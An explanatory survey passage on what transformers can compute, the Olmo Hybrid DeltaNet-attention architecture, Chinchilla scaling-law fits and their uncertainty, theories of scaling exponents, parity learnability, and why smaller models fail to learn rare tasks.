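Theorists found it hard to say exactly what transformers can compute, because the answer kept changing with details of the mathematical model. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) lists some of them, including the kind of attention, the way the network encodes positions, and the precision of its numbers. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, proved that most of these details stop mattering once the input has polynomially many blanks. What remains is the precision and the depth:

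| Bits per number | Fixed number of layers | Layers repeated about log n times |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | AC0 | AC1 |
| Growing as log n | TC0 | TC1 |

AC1 and TC1 are the same as AC0 and TC0, except that the circuit's depth can grow as log n. The transformers in each entry can solve every problem in the listed class and no others. The results hold for any width up to a polynomial in n, as long as each position has at least about log n bits in total, since with fewer bits the network could not tell the positions apart.

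Precision matters because a threshold gate may have to count up to n, and a number with a fixed number of bits can't hold a count that large. A wider network has more of these numbers, but it still can't combine them into one large count in a fixed number of layers. About log n bits are enough for a single number to hold the count, and more bits don't enlarge the function class.

Real models use number formats of a fixed size, but that doesn't necessarily confine them to the upper row of the table. The proofs assume fixed-point arithmetic, and Svete and colleagues caution that their limits may not carry over to floating-point numbers, the usual format in practice. Even for fixed-point numbers, 16 bits are enough to count to 65,535, so the limit would matter only on long inputs. Only the intermediate results need the precision, so storing the weights in fewer bits, as developers often do to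 save memory, doesn't take a model out of TC0.

### What depends on unproved conjectures

The claim that width must grow faster than any polynomial depends on the conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NC1, which nobody had proved as of August 2026. Widely held conjectures like this could turn out to be false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their AI models had disproved the 1999 Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computer-checked proof covers a weaker theorem than the one the company announced.

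If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, a transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width could follow any number of swaps. The required width might still be impractically large, because n¹⁰⁰ is also a polynomial. The 3-SAT algorithm that Anthropic announced is similarly impractical. It beats brute force only on puzzles with more than 10^10,000 variables, according to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026).

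Several of the results need no conjecture, including the constructions with log n layers and with long chains of thought, and the proof that AC0 is smaller than TC0. London and Kanade also prove that, for transformers with constant precision and polynomially many blanks, adding enough layers to any fixed number makes it possible to solve new problems. The measurements on trained networks don't rely on any theorem, so they would also stand if a conjecture proved false.

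### Changing the architecture and keeping the size

Making a model bigger usually changes its function class too, which makes it hard to tell whether the size or the function class lowers the loss. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects. They started from Olmo 3, a transformer with 6.8 billion parameters, and replaced three out of every four attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers. The resulting hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters.

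A Gated DeltaNet layer reads the text from left to right and maintains a table of numbers S, which it updates at every token:

S_new = α × S_old × (I − 2β kkᵀ) + vkᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, and the layer computes α, β and the vectors k and v from the current token. If k is (1, −1)/√2 and β is close to 1, the part in brackets is close to a matrix that exchanges two columns of S, so the layer can carry out a swap. Without the factor of 2, the same k and β would replace both columns with their average, erasing the difference between them.

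Such layers can follow any number of swaps at a fixed depth. But S has a fixed size, so they can't look up an arbitrary item in a long text, although attention can do this easily. Merrill and colleagues combine the two demands in a task where a program swaps several variables many times and the model must then use one of them to find an entry in a long list. They prove that a hybrid can do this at any length. A network made only of recurrent layers with a fixed-size state cannot, and neither can a transformer if TC0 is smaller than NC1.

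Small trained models behaved as the theory predicts. The transformer failed on long sequences of swaps, the purely recurrent network failed on lookups in long lists, and the hybrid did well on both tasks and on their combination. Without the factor of 2, the hybrid's accuracy after 128 swaps fell to 36%.

At full size, both models trained on about 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid matched the transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and the transformer's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer. After further training on selected data, the hybrid led in all five main groups of tests, though by varying amounts (70.9 against 67.3 on science questions, but only 32.9 against 32.1 on code). On a test of retrieval from texts of 64,000 tokens, it scored 85.0 against 70.9. It scored 76.9 when extended to long texts with the method used for Olmo 3, so more than half of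 that lead came with a different extension method.

After post-training, the hybrid still led the transformer on MMLU but scored lower on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, with 10.2 to the transformer's 20.4. Merrill and colleagues reused post-training data designed for Olmo 3 and expect better-suited data to help.

They also trained smaller models of both kinds, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each. The clearest difference was in the coefficient of the term that shrinks as training data grows, which was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. They project from these fits that a 70-billion-parameter transformer would need about 1.9 times as many tokens as a hybrid of the same size. But the projections are uncertain. For a budget of 10²² operations, the hybrid's predicted loss is 0.042 lower than the transformer's, with a 95% interval from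 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

It isn't obvious why the ability to follow swaps should help a model predict ordinary text. Merrill and colleagues offer a theory that treats language modelling as a large collection of separate skills, and they add three assumptions:

1. An architecture can either express a skill or not, and the chance of this is the same for common and rare skills.
2. Once a model has learned a skill, its loss on that skill is at least as low if the architecture can express it.
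3. A skill that the architecture can express takes no more parameters or training examples than one it can't. For the others, the model has to approximate the skill with something like a large lookup table.

If expressible skills are strictly better in at least one of these respects, a more expressive architecture has a lower loss. This is not very surprising, since the assumptions already put inexpressible skills at a disadvantage. The theory also doesn't establish how much of real text requires skills that a transformer cannot express.

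Removing the factor of 2 is a more direct test because it changes expressive power and little else. Without the factor, the small models became much worse at following swaps, but language models predicted text almost equally well. At 1 billion parameters, the hybrid's error on a set of benchmark texts was 0.669 bits per byte with the factor and 0.667 without it, compared with 0.682 for the transformer. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with their theory, though the version without the factor might still be able to solve some problems that transformers can't. The theory fits better with the error of 0.698 for a hybrid that used Mamba2 layers, which are confined to TC0. But Mamba2 also differs from Gated DeltaNet in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate expressive power.

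Olmo Hybrid is therefore good evidence that architecture matters at a fixed size, but weaker evidence that the larger function class is the reason. Even if it is, the larger class may affect how fast the model learns. The measurements best fit a version of the theory in which inexpressible skills take more training examples but reach the same loss. In that case, a transformer with enough extra data would catch up with the hybrid.

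## What the terms of a scaling law measure

Researchers use scaling laws to estimate whether extra data makes up for the limits of an architecture when those limits come from model size. Comparing one pair of models can't settle this, so they train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record each final loss, and fit a formula to the results. In the most widely used formula, one term is supposed to measure the loss that comes from the function class alone.

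### From a pure power law to a formula with a floor

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that with plentiful data, loss was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplied the loss by about 0.95. For large models with limited data, loss was proportional to D^−0.095, where D is the number of training tokens. Both formulas imply that loss approaches zero as N or D grows, but Kaplan and colleagues expected the trends to flatten before that.

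Kaplan and colleagues also recommended using most of any extra compute to add parameters. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of this advice to the learning-rate schedule, which makes the adjustments to the parameters smaller as training proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models, which makes training on less data look less effective than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run and found that parameters and data should grow in roughly equal proportion.

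They fitted the losses of more than 400 models with this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The size term, A/N^α, shrinks only when the model gets larger, and the data term, B/D^β, only when the model trains on more tokens. The fit determines the constants E, A, B, α and β.

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret the size term as the difference in loss between an ideal predictor, whose loss is E, and the best function that a transformer with N parameters can compute. They interpret the data term as the additional loss of the learned function, which arises because training takes a limited number of steps on a limited sample. If they are right, the size term measures the improvement that only a larger function class can bring.

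### Two sets of constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the fit by reconstructing the data from a published chart, where the colour of each point encoded a loss. They recovered 245 runs, set aside five outliers, and got noticeably different constants from the other 240:

| Constant | Original fit | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
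| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The original constants in this table come from comments in the source file of Hoffmann and colleagues' paper. The printed version rounds β to 0.28, which by itself raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. A larger problem was that the fitting program stopped too early because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them. This also made their confidence intervals far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

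The refit is the better guide because it implies about 20 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which matches the other two methods Hoffmann and colleagues used and how they trained Chinchilla. The original constants imply about 70.

With the refitted constants, the formula also explains why Chinchilla beat Gopher, which has four times as many parameters. Gopher's size term is 0.031 lower than Chinchilla's (0.050 against 0.081). But Gopher trained on far less text, so its data term is 0.057 higher (0.132 against 0.075). The predicted total loss is 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla.

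### When data cannot replace size

At a fixed budget of C ≈ 6ND operations, making a model 1% larger means training it on about 1% fewer tokens. The first change lowers the size term by about α% of itself, and the second raises the data term by about β% of itself. At the best split the two effects cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

So for a compute-optimal model, the data term is α/β times the size term, and the loss above E is

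(1 + α/β) × A/N^α

Now take a smaller model with n parameters. Unlimited data would remove its whole data term but leave its size term, so its loss can never fall below E + A/n^α. This floor is higher than the larger model's loss whenever A/n^α is greater than (1 + α/β) × A/N^α, which means whenever

N/n > (1 + α/β)^(1/α)

The right-hand side is 10.1 with the original constants and 6.8 with the refit. According to the refitted formula, a compute-optimal model more than about seven times larger reaches a loss that the smaller model can never reach. A smaller ratio is enough if the larger model has trained for longer than is compute-optimal. If both had unlimited data, any difference in size would leave a gap in loss.

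This puts a number on the test from *Why Larger Models Learn More*, which asks whether unlimited data would bring the smaller model's loss below the larger one's. The answer can depend on which fit one uses. Compare a model of 10 billion parameters with one of 70 billion, the size of Chinchilla:

| Predicted loss | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.921 | 1.974 |
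| 10 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 2.000 | 2.053 |
| 10 billion parameters, unlimited tokens | 1.858 | 1.978 |

The original fit predicts that the smaller model would catch up after about 25 trillion tokens. That is 18 times as much text, but only about 2.5 times as much training compute, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. The refit predicts that it would never catch up.

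The margin in the refit is 0.004, which is much too small to trust. Lowering β from 0.3658 to 0.3638, a tenth of its standard error, would reverse the result if the other constants stayed the same. The constants vary together, so this is only a rough check, but the ratio of 70 billion parameters to 10 billion is 7, very close to the refit's threshold of 6.8. For a ratio of 2 or 50, the two fits would agree.

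The question matters in practice because many developers train small models for much longer than is compute-optimal. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising training loss at a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use may spend more on training to get a model that is cheaper to run. As such a model trains for longer, the size term makes up a larger share of its remaining avoidable loss.

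### Is the floor a limit of the function class?

Nobody observed the best function in either class, so the training runs don't rule out that, even beyond the critical ratio, the smaller network can compute a function as good as the one the larger network learned.

Each point in the fit is the loss of a function learned in training. The fit divides this loss into a part that shrinks with more data and a part that doesn't. Suppose training always stops short of the best function a small network could compute, however much text it gets, and that this shortfall is smaller in larger networks. The shortfall would depend on network size N but not on the amount of data D, so the fit would include it in the size term. The floor E + A/n^α therefore estimates the loss that a given training method reaches with unlimited data on a network of size n, which may be higher than the lowest loss that network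 could achieve.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters with two algorithms, Adam and AdamW. AdamW gave better models at both sizes, even though changing the algorithm doesn't change the function class. The experiment doesn't show whether AdamW lowers the floor or just gets closer to it in the same number of steps. Experiments on why small models fall short are needed to determine how much of the size term comes from training.

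The floor also holds only for the kind of data the runs used. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to models that mostly saw each piece of text once, from one mixture. "Unlimited data" therefore means unlimited fresh text of the same quality, and a better mixture could change all five constants.

Estimating the floor also requires extrapolation, because the floor is the predicted loss after infinitely many tokens, while the runs behind the original fit used 5 to 500 billion tokens and models of up to about 16 billion parameters. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested how well the formula works near the edges of such data, using 404 runs from an earlier project called Farseer and 134 of their own. The formula was accurate in the middle of each grid, but its errors reached several percent where model size and data were most out of balance. This includes small models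 trained on very large amounts of data, which is where one would look for the floor. An error of 3% on a loss of 2 is 0.06, about fifteen times the margin between the two models above.

The errors arise because the formula adds the size and data terms, which implies that extra parameters lower the loss by the same amount however much data there is. In the Farseer runs, increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the sum of the separate effects. Videau and colleagues therefore proposed

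L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

which becomes the original formula when k is 1. The fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45 on the two grids, and the errors fell substantially. On the reconstructed Chinchilla data k was about 0.77, closer to 1, and the new formula was about as accurate as the old one.

The critical size ratio is still (1 + α/β)^(1/α) after this change, though with different exponents, because raising the sum to a power k doesn't alter which of two sums is larger. On the full Farseer grid, the additive formula gives a ratio of about 16 and the new one about 6.5. On Videau and colleagues' own grid, they give about 9 and 3. The ratio's value therefore depends heavily on the choice of formula. Its existence is also partly an assumption, because all of these formulas contain a floor that depends on size.

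The estimate of E is even less reliable. Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted E as the entropy, or true unpredictability, of natural text. On the full Farseer grid, switching to the new formula lowered the estimate of E from 0.45 to 0.03 for the same text. Videau and colleagues don't conclude that text is almost perfectly predictable. None of their runs reached the point where loss stops falling, so the data can't distinguish a constant from a term that shrinks very slowly.

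Even with the formula fixed, very different constants can fit the same runs. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the additive formula to four published sets of runs, including the Chinchilla data. They used the standard method, with 3,125 starting points, and then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. Of these, they picked the fits with the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times the largest training budget. The compute that these two fits implied for reaching a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

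Some of this spread comes from poor optimisation, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum, but better optimisation does not always remove it. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits with errors within 1% of the minimum whose compute estimates differed by a factor of about 75. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) similarly reports that the additive formula fits the Chinchilla runs well but predicts held-out runs less accurately as the gap in compute grows.

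Advice on how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data can be more reliable than these long-range predictions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that when α and β are nearly equal, the best number of tokens per parameter hardly changes with the budget. They are nearly equal in the refit, so it supports the rule of 20 tokens per parameter much better than any claim about what a small model could never learn.

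### Where the exponents come from

The exponent α determines how quickly the size term shrinks. Hoffmann and colleagues expected a value of about 1/2 from the theory of two-layer networks but measured 0.34. Several theories that try to explain such values differ on what a larger network does better.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) starts from the geometry of the data. Images and sentences have a huge number of possible forms, but realistic ones may vary in only d independent ways. In this theory, a network divides the d-dimensional space of realistic inputs into small regions and makes a simple approximation in each. Halving the width of every region takes 2^d times as many regions, and therefore about 2^d times as many parameters. The count is the same as in the grid construction for universal approximation, except that d is now the number of ways real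 data vary, which may be much smaller than the number of inputs.

In this theory, the exponent is proportional to 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions of the data. If the network approximates a smooth target with straight pieces, the exponent is at least 4/d. If it were exactly 4/d, an exponent of 0.35 would correspond to data with between 11 and 12 dimensions. Bahri and colleagues found good agreement with the theory when they trained networks to imitate other networks on inputs of known dimension, but the relationship was less clear on standard image datasets. If the theory is right, a larger network computes a finer version of the same approximation, and its loss falls smoothly because the pieces get smaller.

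Another group of theories starts from how often patterns occur. In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) assume that the k-th most common pattern has a frequency proportional to k^−a, and that a network learns common patterns before rare ones. The remaining loss is the total frequency of the patterns it hasn't learned. If a network with N parameters can learn about N^γ patterns, the size exponent is γ(a − 1) and the data exponent is (a − 1)/a.

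Putting the refitted exponents into these formulas gives a ≈ 1.58 and γ ≈ 0.60. The number of learned patterns would then have to grow more slowly than the number of parameters, but in the memorisation experiments storage mostly grew in proportion to size. Zou and colleagues allow for this by treating γ as a measure of how efficiently an architecture uses its parameters, but they assume that capacity grows as a power of N and don't derive it. Their theory also leaves open whether a small network misses rare patterns because no parameter setting can hold them all or because training fails to find a setting that does.

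Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, attribute the exponent to redundancy in the data. They study kernel regression, a method that predicts new cases from their similarity to known ones, and derive an error proportional to n^−x for n training examples, with

x = 2s/(2s + ρ)

where s measures the smoothness of the target and ρ the redundancy of the data. More redundancy makes x smaller, so each additional example helps less. This may help explain the data term, but the derivation concerns the number of examples and doesn't explain why loss falls as parameters are added. The paper's notation also has a problem. It describes the data's spectrum with a formula that gets flatter as redundancy falls, while its explanation requires a steeper one.

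### Width, depth and averaging

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents are the same for a wide range of data and follow from how transformers work. They split the size term into one part for width m and another for depth ℓ:

L = c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

Here L₀ is the irreducible loss, and the coefficients c_D, c_m and c_ℓ depend on the data and the architecture. The paper attributes the exponent of 1/3 in the data term to the step that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, which slows learning predictably as the model becomes more confident.

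The width part comes from superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their representations overlap and interfere, and this interference falls as 1/m. The depth part comes from averaging. In this account, most layers make small, similar corrections to the same estimate, and if their errors are independent, the squared error of the combined estimate falls as 1/ℓ. Liu and Gore would expect 1/ℓ³ if the layers instead worked like successive small steps along a smooth path, but they find that the evidence supports averaging.

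Doubling both width and depth multiplies a transformer's parameter count by about eight and halves both parts of the size term. This gives an exponent of 1/3 for N, close to the 0.34 and 0.35 of the two Chinchilla fits. If α and β both equal 1/3, the critical size ratio is (1 + 1)³ = 8, between the 6.8 of the refit and the 10.1 of the original.

The averaging account also affects how to interpret the theorems about depth and long series of swaps. If trained layers mostly average out each other's errors, much of the loss reduction from depth has little to do with sequential computation. Kaplan and colleagues had already suggested that a transformer's shape might affect loss so little because deep transformers effectively behave like ensembles of shallower ones. A network could still use its depth for sequential computation on the few tokens that need it, with little effect on the average loss.

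The evidence for the theory is suggestive. Liu and Gore fixed the exponents in advance and still fit the Pythia models, the Chinchilla data and the Farseer runs well. But they could use only six Pythia models to estimate the effects of width and depth, and the Farseer runs can't separate those effects because their models kept width proportional to depth. The exponent also depends on the formula. When Videau and colleagues fitted the Farseer runs with their coupled formula, the size-dependent part of the floor fell as N^−0.13, much more slowly than N^(−1/3). Both formulas fit the observed runs fairly well, but their predictions diverge for larger models.

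A network's shape gives another check. From the Chinchilla data, Liu and Gore estimate that width should be about 64 times depth, and that any ratio from 20 to 180 adds less than 5% to the reducible loss. This agrees with the general finding that moderate changes of shape have little effect on loss, but the agreement is worse for more extreme shapes. With the same coefficients, the size term of Kaplan and colleagues' 6-layer network would be almost twice that of their 48-layer one. At about 1.5 billion parameters, the refitted size term is roughly 0.3, so the 6-layer network's loss should be higher by about that much. Kaplan and colleagues measured a difference of at most 3%, or about 0.07. However, they used different data, and six layers may be too few for Liu and Gore's formula, which is intended for large networks.

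### Similar exponents with opposite changes inside the network

A measured exponent may fit several of these theories, so it can reveal little about the cause. In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to classify images of handwritten digits and items of clothing, among others. In one series they widened the network while keeping a small dataset fixed, and in the other they added data while keeping a small network fixed. Test loss followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.5 in both series.

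They then used the neural tangent kernel to study how the networks learned. The kernel is a table showing, for every pair of inputs, how strongly a small training step on one changes the network's output for the other. They calculated its effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the outputs change during learning. At the point of lowest test loss, the effective rank was generally higher in wider networks, and it was lower with more data. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that a small network can't represent everything in a large dataset and does better by concentrating on the most useful directions.

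Extra width also made the kernel stronger overall at the start of training, but did not change how fast its strength grew as training loss fell. Extra data made it grow faster from the same starting strength. The two kinds of scaling therefore produced nearly the same exponent through opposite changes in the network, which the loss curves alone would not have shown.

The exponents also differed from earlier results. Bahri and colleagues had derived and measured an exponent of 1 for the same two kinds of experiment, but Nikolaou and colleagues could not reproduce it. They suggest that different learning rates and starting weights may be the reason. These were small vision networks, and language models may behave differently. But if the learning rate can change an exponent, the exponent partly describes the training procedure, and it alone can't measure how fast the function class grows.

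## Functions a model can represent and functions training finds

When a small network ends training with a higher loss than a large one, there are three possible reasons. Its function class may contain no function with a loss as low. The class may contain one that the training procedure can't reach from the available data. Or the procedure could have reached one, but this particular run stopped too early or started from unlucky random weights. A larger function class is strictly necessary only in the first case. In the other two, a better training method, a different mixture of data or a longer run might be enough. Scaling laws describe only the losses of learned functions, so other experiments are needed to find out which reason applies.

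### Parity

Parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, is the standard example of a function that transformers can represent but usually fail to learn. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that a transformer needs at least two layers to compute it. The proof uses average sensitivity, which is the average number of bits in a string that would change the answer if flipped individually. The average sensitivity of parity on n bits is n, because every flip changes the answer, but for any function that a one-layer transformer can compute, it grows at most slightly faster than √n.

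Earlier two-layer constructions relied on features that ordinary transformers lack, such as position codes that depend on the total length of the input. Kozachinskiy and colleagues give a four-layer construction that uses standard attention without such codes.

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained four-layer transformers of width 256 on strings of 8 to 256 bits, with up to 65,536 examples and five random starts per setting. The networks learned to tell whether ones outnumber zeros and to compute the parity of a few fixed positions within a longer string. But as the strings grew, they failed to learn the parity of the whole string and didn't fit even their training examples.

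The obstacle is finding the right weights, since these networks have more than enough capacity. By the usual rule of thumb they have about 3 million parameters, and at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, they could have memorised 65,536 yes-or-no answers many times over.

Five pretrained language models, with reasoning switched off, also failed at parity on 128 bits. They failed at the majority question too, so their failure may have a different cause. Writing down a running answer after each bit would make parity much easier, just as writing down the cups' positions does for the shell game.

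The gap extends beyond parity. Altabaa and colleagues tested 19 tasks, 17 of which lie in TC0, and the small transformers learned eight of those 17. TC0 is only an upper limit on what transformers can compute, so they may be unable to compute some of the other nine, though they can compute parity.

### How much of parameter space computes parity

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, offer a geometric explanation. Treat each setting of a network's parameters as a point in a space, and ask how much of that space computes parity. The proof counts strings for which no single flip changes the answer. Parity has none. But for almost every setting of a transformer with L layers and width D, the number of such strings is at least

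N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

at every sufficiently large length N. The settings that compute parity at all lengths therefore have zero volume, like a line drawn on a square. A randomly thrown dart will almost certainly miss it.

This theorem assumes an idealised normalisation step. Real transformers add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. Kövér and colleagues prove that, with this constant, no fixed setting can separate yes from no by a fixed margin at every length, for parity or any other function whose answer ever varies. The four-layer construction doesn't contradict this, because Kozachinskiy and colleagues accept an answer however small its margin.

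Zero volume doesn't fully explain the failures in practice. The theorem also covers the function that copies the first bit, yet every network that Kövér and colleagues trained on it, with strings of 100 bits, learned it perfectly. This is possible because the theorem applies only to long enough strings. For a network with 6 layers and a width of 512, the formula gives N^37.6, which exceeds the total number of N-bit strings until N reaches about 310, so the guarantee can't hold for shorter strings. At any one length, the settings that compute parity with some margin take up some volume, since a tiny change to the weights leaves all the answers the same. Experiments suggest that this volume is very small, since at 100 bits, randomly initialised transformers almost always computed functions that were barely sensitive to flipping a single bit.

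*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) identifies another obstacle to training. In networks that compute parity, the loss oscillates strongly around some key parameters, and functions that depend on many bits at once generally need larger weights and have a more sharply curved loss. Training follows the local slope of the loss, which is an unreliable guide when the loss oscillates or curves sharply.

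### Which features a narrow network keeps

Small models also fail at tasks they could easily learn if trained on them alone. Jing Huang, Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues study this in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, starting with a model simple enough to solve exactly.

Each example belongs to one of several tasks, and the network predicts some numbers from the input. A task consists of features, which are independent directions in the input. Each feature's strength, λ, is the amount of variation in the answer that it accounts for. No two tasks share a feature. The network compresses the input into N numbers, where N is its width, then applies a separate set of weights for each task to get the answer.

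If the compressed numbers include a feature, the network can predict that part of the answer perfectly. If they don't, its best guess is the average, and the squared error is λ. When a task makes up a fraction π of the examples, leaving out one of its features adds π × λ to the average loss. Huang and colleagues call π × λ the feature's utility, and the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility.

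Take a common task with 95% of the examples and a rare one with 5%, each with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on:

| Strength | Utility in the common task | Utility in the rare task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.050 |
| 1/4 | 0.238 | 0.013 |
| 1/9 | 0.106 | 0.006 |
| 1/16 | 0.059 | 0.003 |
| 1/25 | 0.038 | 0.002 |

A network of width 4 learns four features of the common task and none of the rare one, because the common task's fourth feature reduces the average loss by 0.059, while the rare task's first feature would reduce it by only 0.050. The network learns the rare task's first feature at width 5 and its second at width 10, though a network trained on the rare task alone would learn the first at width 1. Adding the fifth unit cuts the loss on the rare task by 61%, but the average loss by only 17%.

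The width-4 network already computes the best function in its class, so no training method could lower its average loss. Its class contains functions that handle the rare feature and functions that handle four common ones, but none that do both. Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the limits of what a small network can express are not the issue is therefore true for each task separately, but not for the mixture. In this simplified model, the wider network's advantage comes entirely from its larger function class, as premise 3 claims.

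The data still determine which function is best. If the rare task made up 6% of the examples, its first feature would have a utility of 0.060, compared with 0.059 for the fourth common feature, so a width-4 network would learn it. A small change to the data mixture can therefore help one task as much as widening the network.

In experiments with 32 tasks, the losses closely followed this rule. Huang and colleagues also extended some runs from 100,000 steps to a million, and performance on the tasks a network had no room for stayed close to guessing.

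### Forgetting between rare examples

The rule gives the best function for each width, but training still has to find it. After a network learns something from a rare example, it trains on common examples for many steps, which can overwrite what it learned. Huang and colleagues prove that the push from the common tasks is at most proportional to the square root of the common signal the network hasn't yet captured. A wider network can capture more of that signal, so the push gets weaker.

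They also prove that training removes a rare feature if its utility is below that of the weakest common feature in the network. In the example, the weakest common feature at width 4 has a utility of 0.059, so training removes the rare feature, which has a utility of 0.050. At width 5, the competing common feature has a utility of only 0.038, so the network learns the rare feature instead.

A network with a single unit illustrates how fast forgetting can be. Suppose the unit mostly follows a common feature but has tilted slightly towards a rare one. Each training step on the common feature shrinks the tilt by a factor of about 1 − 2η, where η is the step size. If η is 0.001, 82% of the tilt remains after 100 such steps and 8% after 1,280.

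To separate forgetting from a lack of data, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then put all the missed examples into one batch, so the network saw as many rare examples as before, but in bursts. Longer gaps reduced how much networks of every width retained about the rare task, and the effect was much stronger in narrow networks. These lost nearly all of what they learned from each burst before the next, while wide networks retained enough to build on. The length of the gap changed neither the function class nor the total amount of data, so this part of the shortfall came from training.

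### A hidden task in ordinary text

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same effects in language models. They trained five versions of OLMo, an open family of transformers, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. The models are named 4M to 4B, and their full parameter counts range from 7.0 million to 4.7 billion.

Researchers inserted artificial tasks into the model's training text. They picked 100 unrelated tokens and gave each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In one task, the model saw two of these tokens and had to predict a third token indicating whether the first token's number was smaller. In another, it had to add the two numbers and keep only the last two digits of the sum. Each task had 10,000 possible pairs, and training used only half of them, so the model had to work out the hidden numbers to do well on the rest.

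Larger models learned rarer tasks. When the comparison task appeared 10 to 100 times in a batch of about 4 million tokens, models of all sizes had about the same loss on the task at a given loss on ordinary text. Size affected only how quickly they learned. At one example per batch, the smaller models departed from this pattern one after another as their loss on the task levelled off. Models again learned worse when the examples came in bursts.

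Huang and colleagues found more direct evidence of interference in the weights most involved in the task. They compared the direction in which ordinary text pushed these weights with the direction that would improve the task. The similarity, which is zero for unrelated directions, averaged 0.10 and fluctuated widely in the 20M model. In the 1B model it was almost exactly zero, so ordinary text mostly did not affect the task.

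The small models succeeded with the more frequent version of the task, which suggests that their function classes include ways of doing it. It's less clear whether they could do it without getting worse at something else, since the width-4 network in the simplified model could not. The runs were also fairly short for such rare examples. At one example per batch, a model sees each training pair only about ten times in 50,000 batches, and Huang and colleagues didn't test models trained for much longer than usual.

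### The exponents in the scaling argument

The same paper also argues from published scaling laws that a small model can never reach part of what a large one learns. It gives the Chinchilla law's exponents as 0.46 for parameters and 0.51 for data, but Hoffmann and colleagues published 0.34 and 0.28. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits the law to a different collection of web text and gets 0.353 for both exponents.

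The 0.46 is probably instead the exponent for how fast the optimal model size grows with compute. The original constants give 0.2849/(0.3392 + 0.2849) ≈ 0.46 for that exponent, and *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists the same figure.

Huang and colleagues compare 0.46 with an exponent of 0.34 for compute-optimal training and attribute the small model's disadvantage to the difference. In the additive formula, these two exponents are equal. The earlier derivation still gives a gap once the size ratio is large enough, so the conclusion still holds. But the quoted exponents would give a critical size ratio of 4.0 instead of the 6.8 from the refit, which overstates the importance of size.

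### Competition between individual tokens

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, found competition without inserting any special task. They trained language models of 14 million to 472 million parameters and also examined OLMo models of 1 billion and 7 billion. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the loss falls along a straight line for the first 4,000 to 6,000 steps and then bends onto a much flatter one. They call this loss deceleration. If the bend comes at step t with loss L, the loss at a later step T is about

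L × (t/T)^r

The exponent r was 0.013 for the smallest model and 0.035 for the 472-million-parameter model. After the bend, doubling the number of steps therefore lowered the loss by 0.9% in the smallest model and 2.4% in the larger one.

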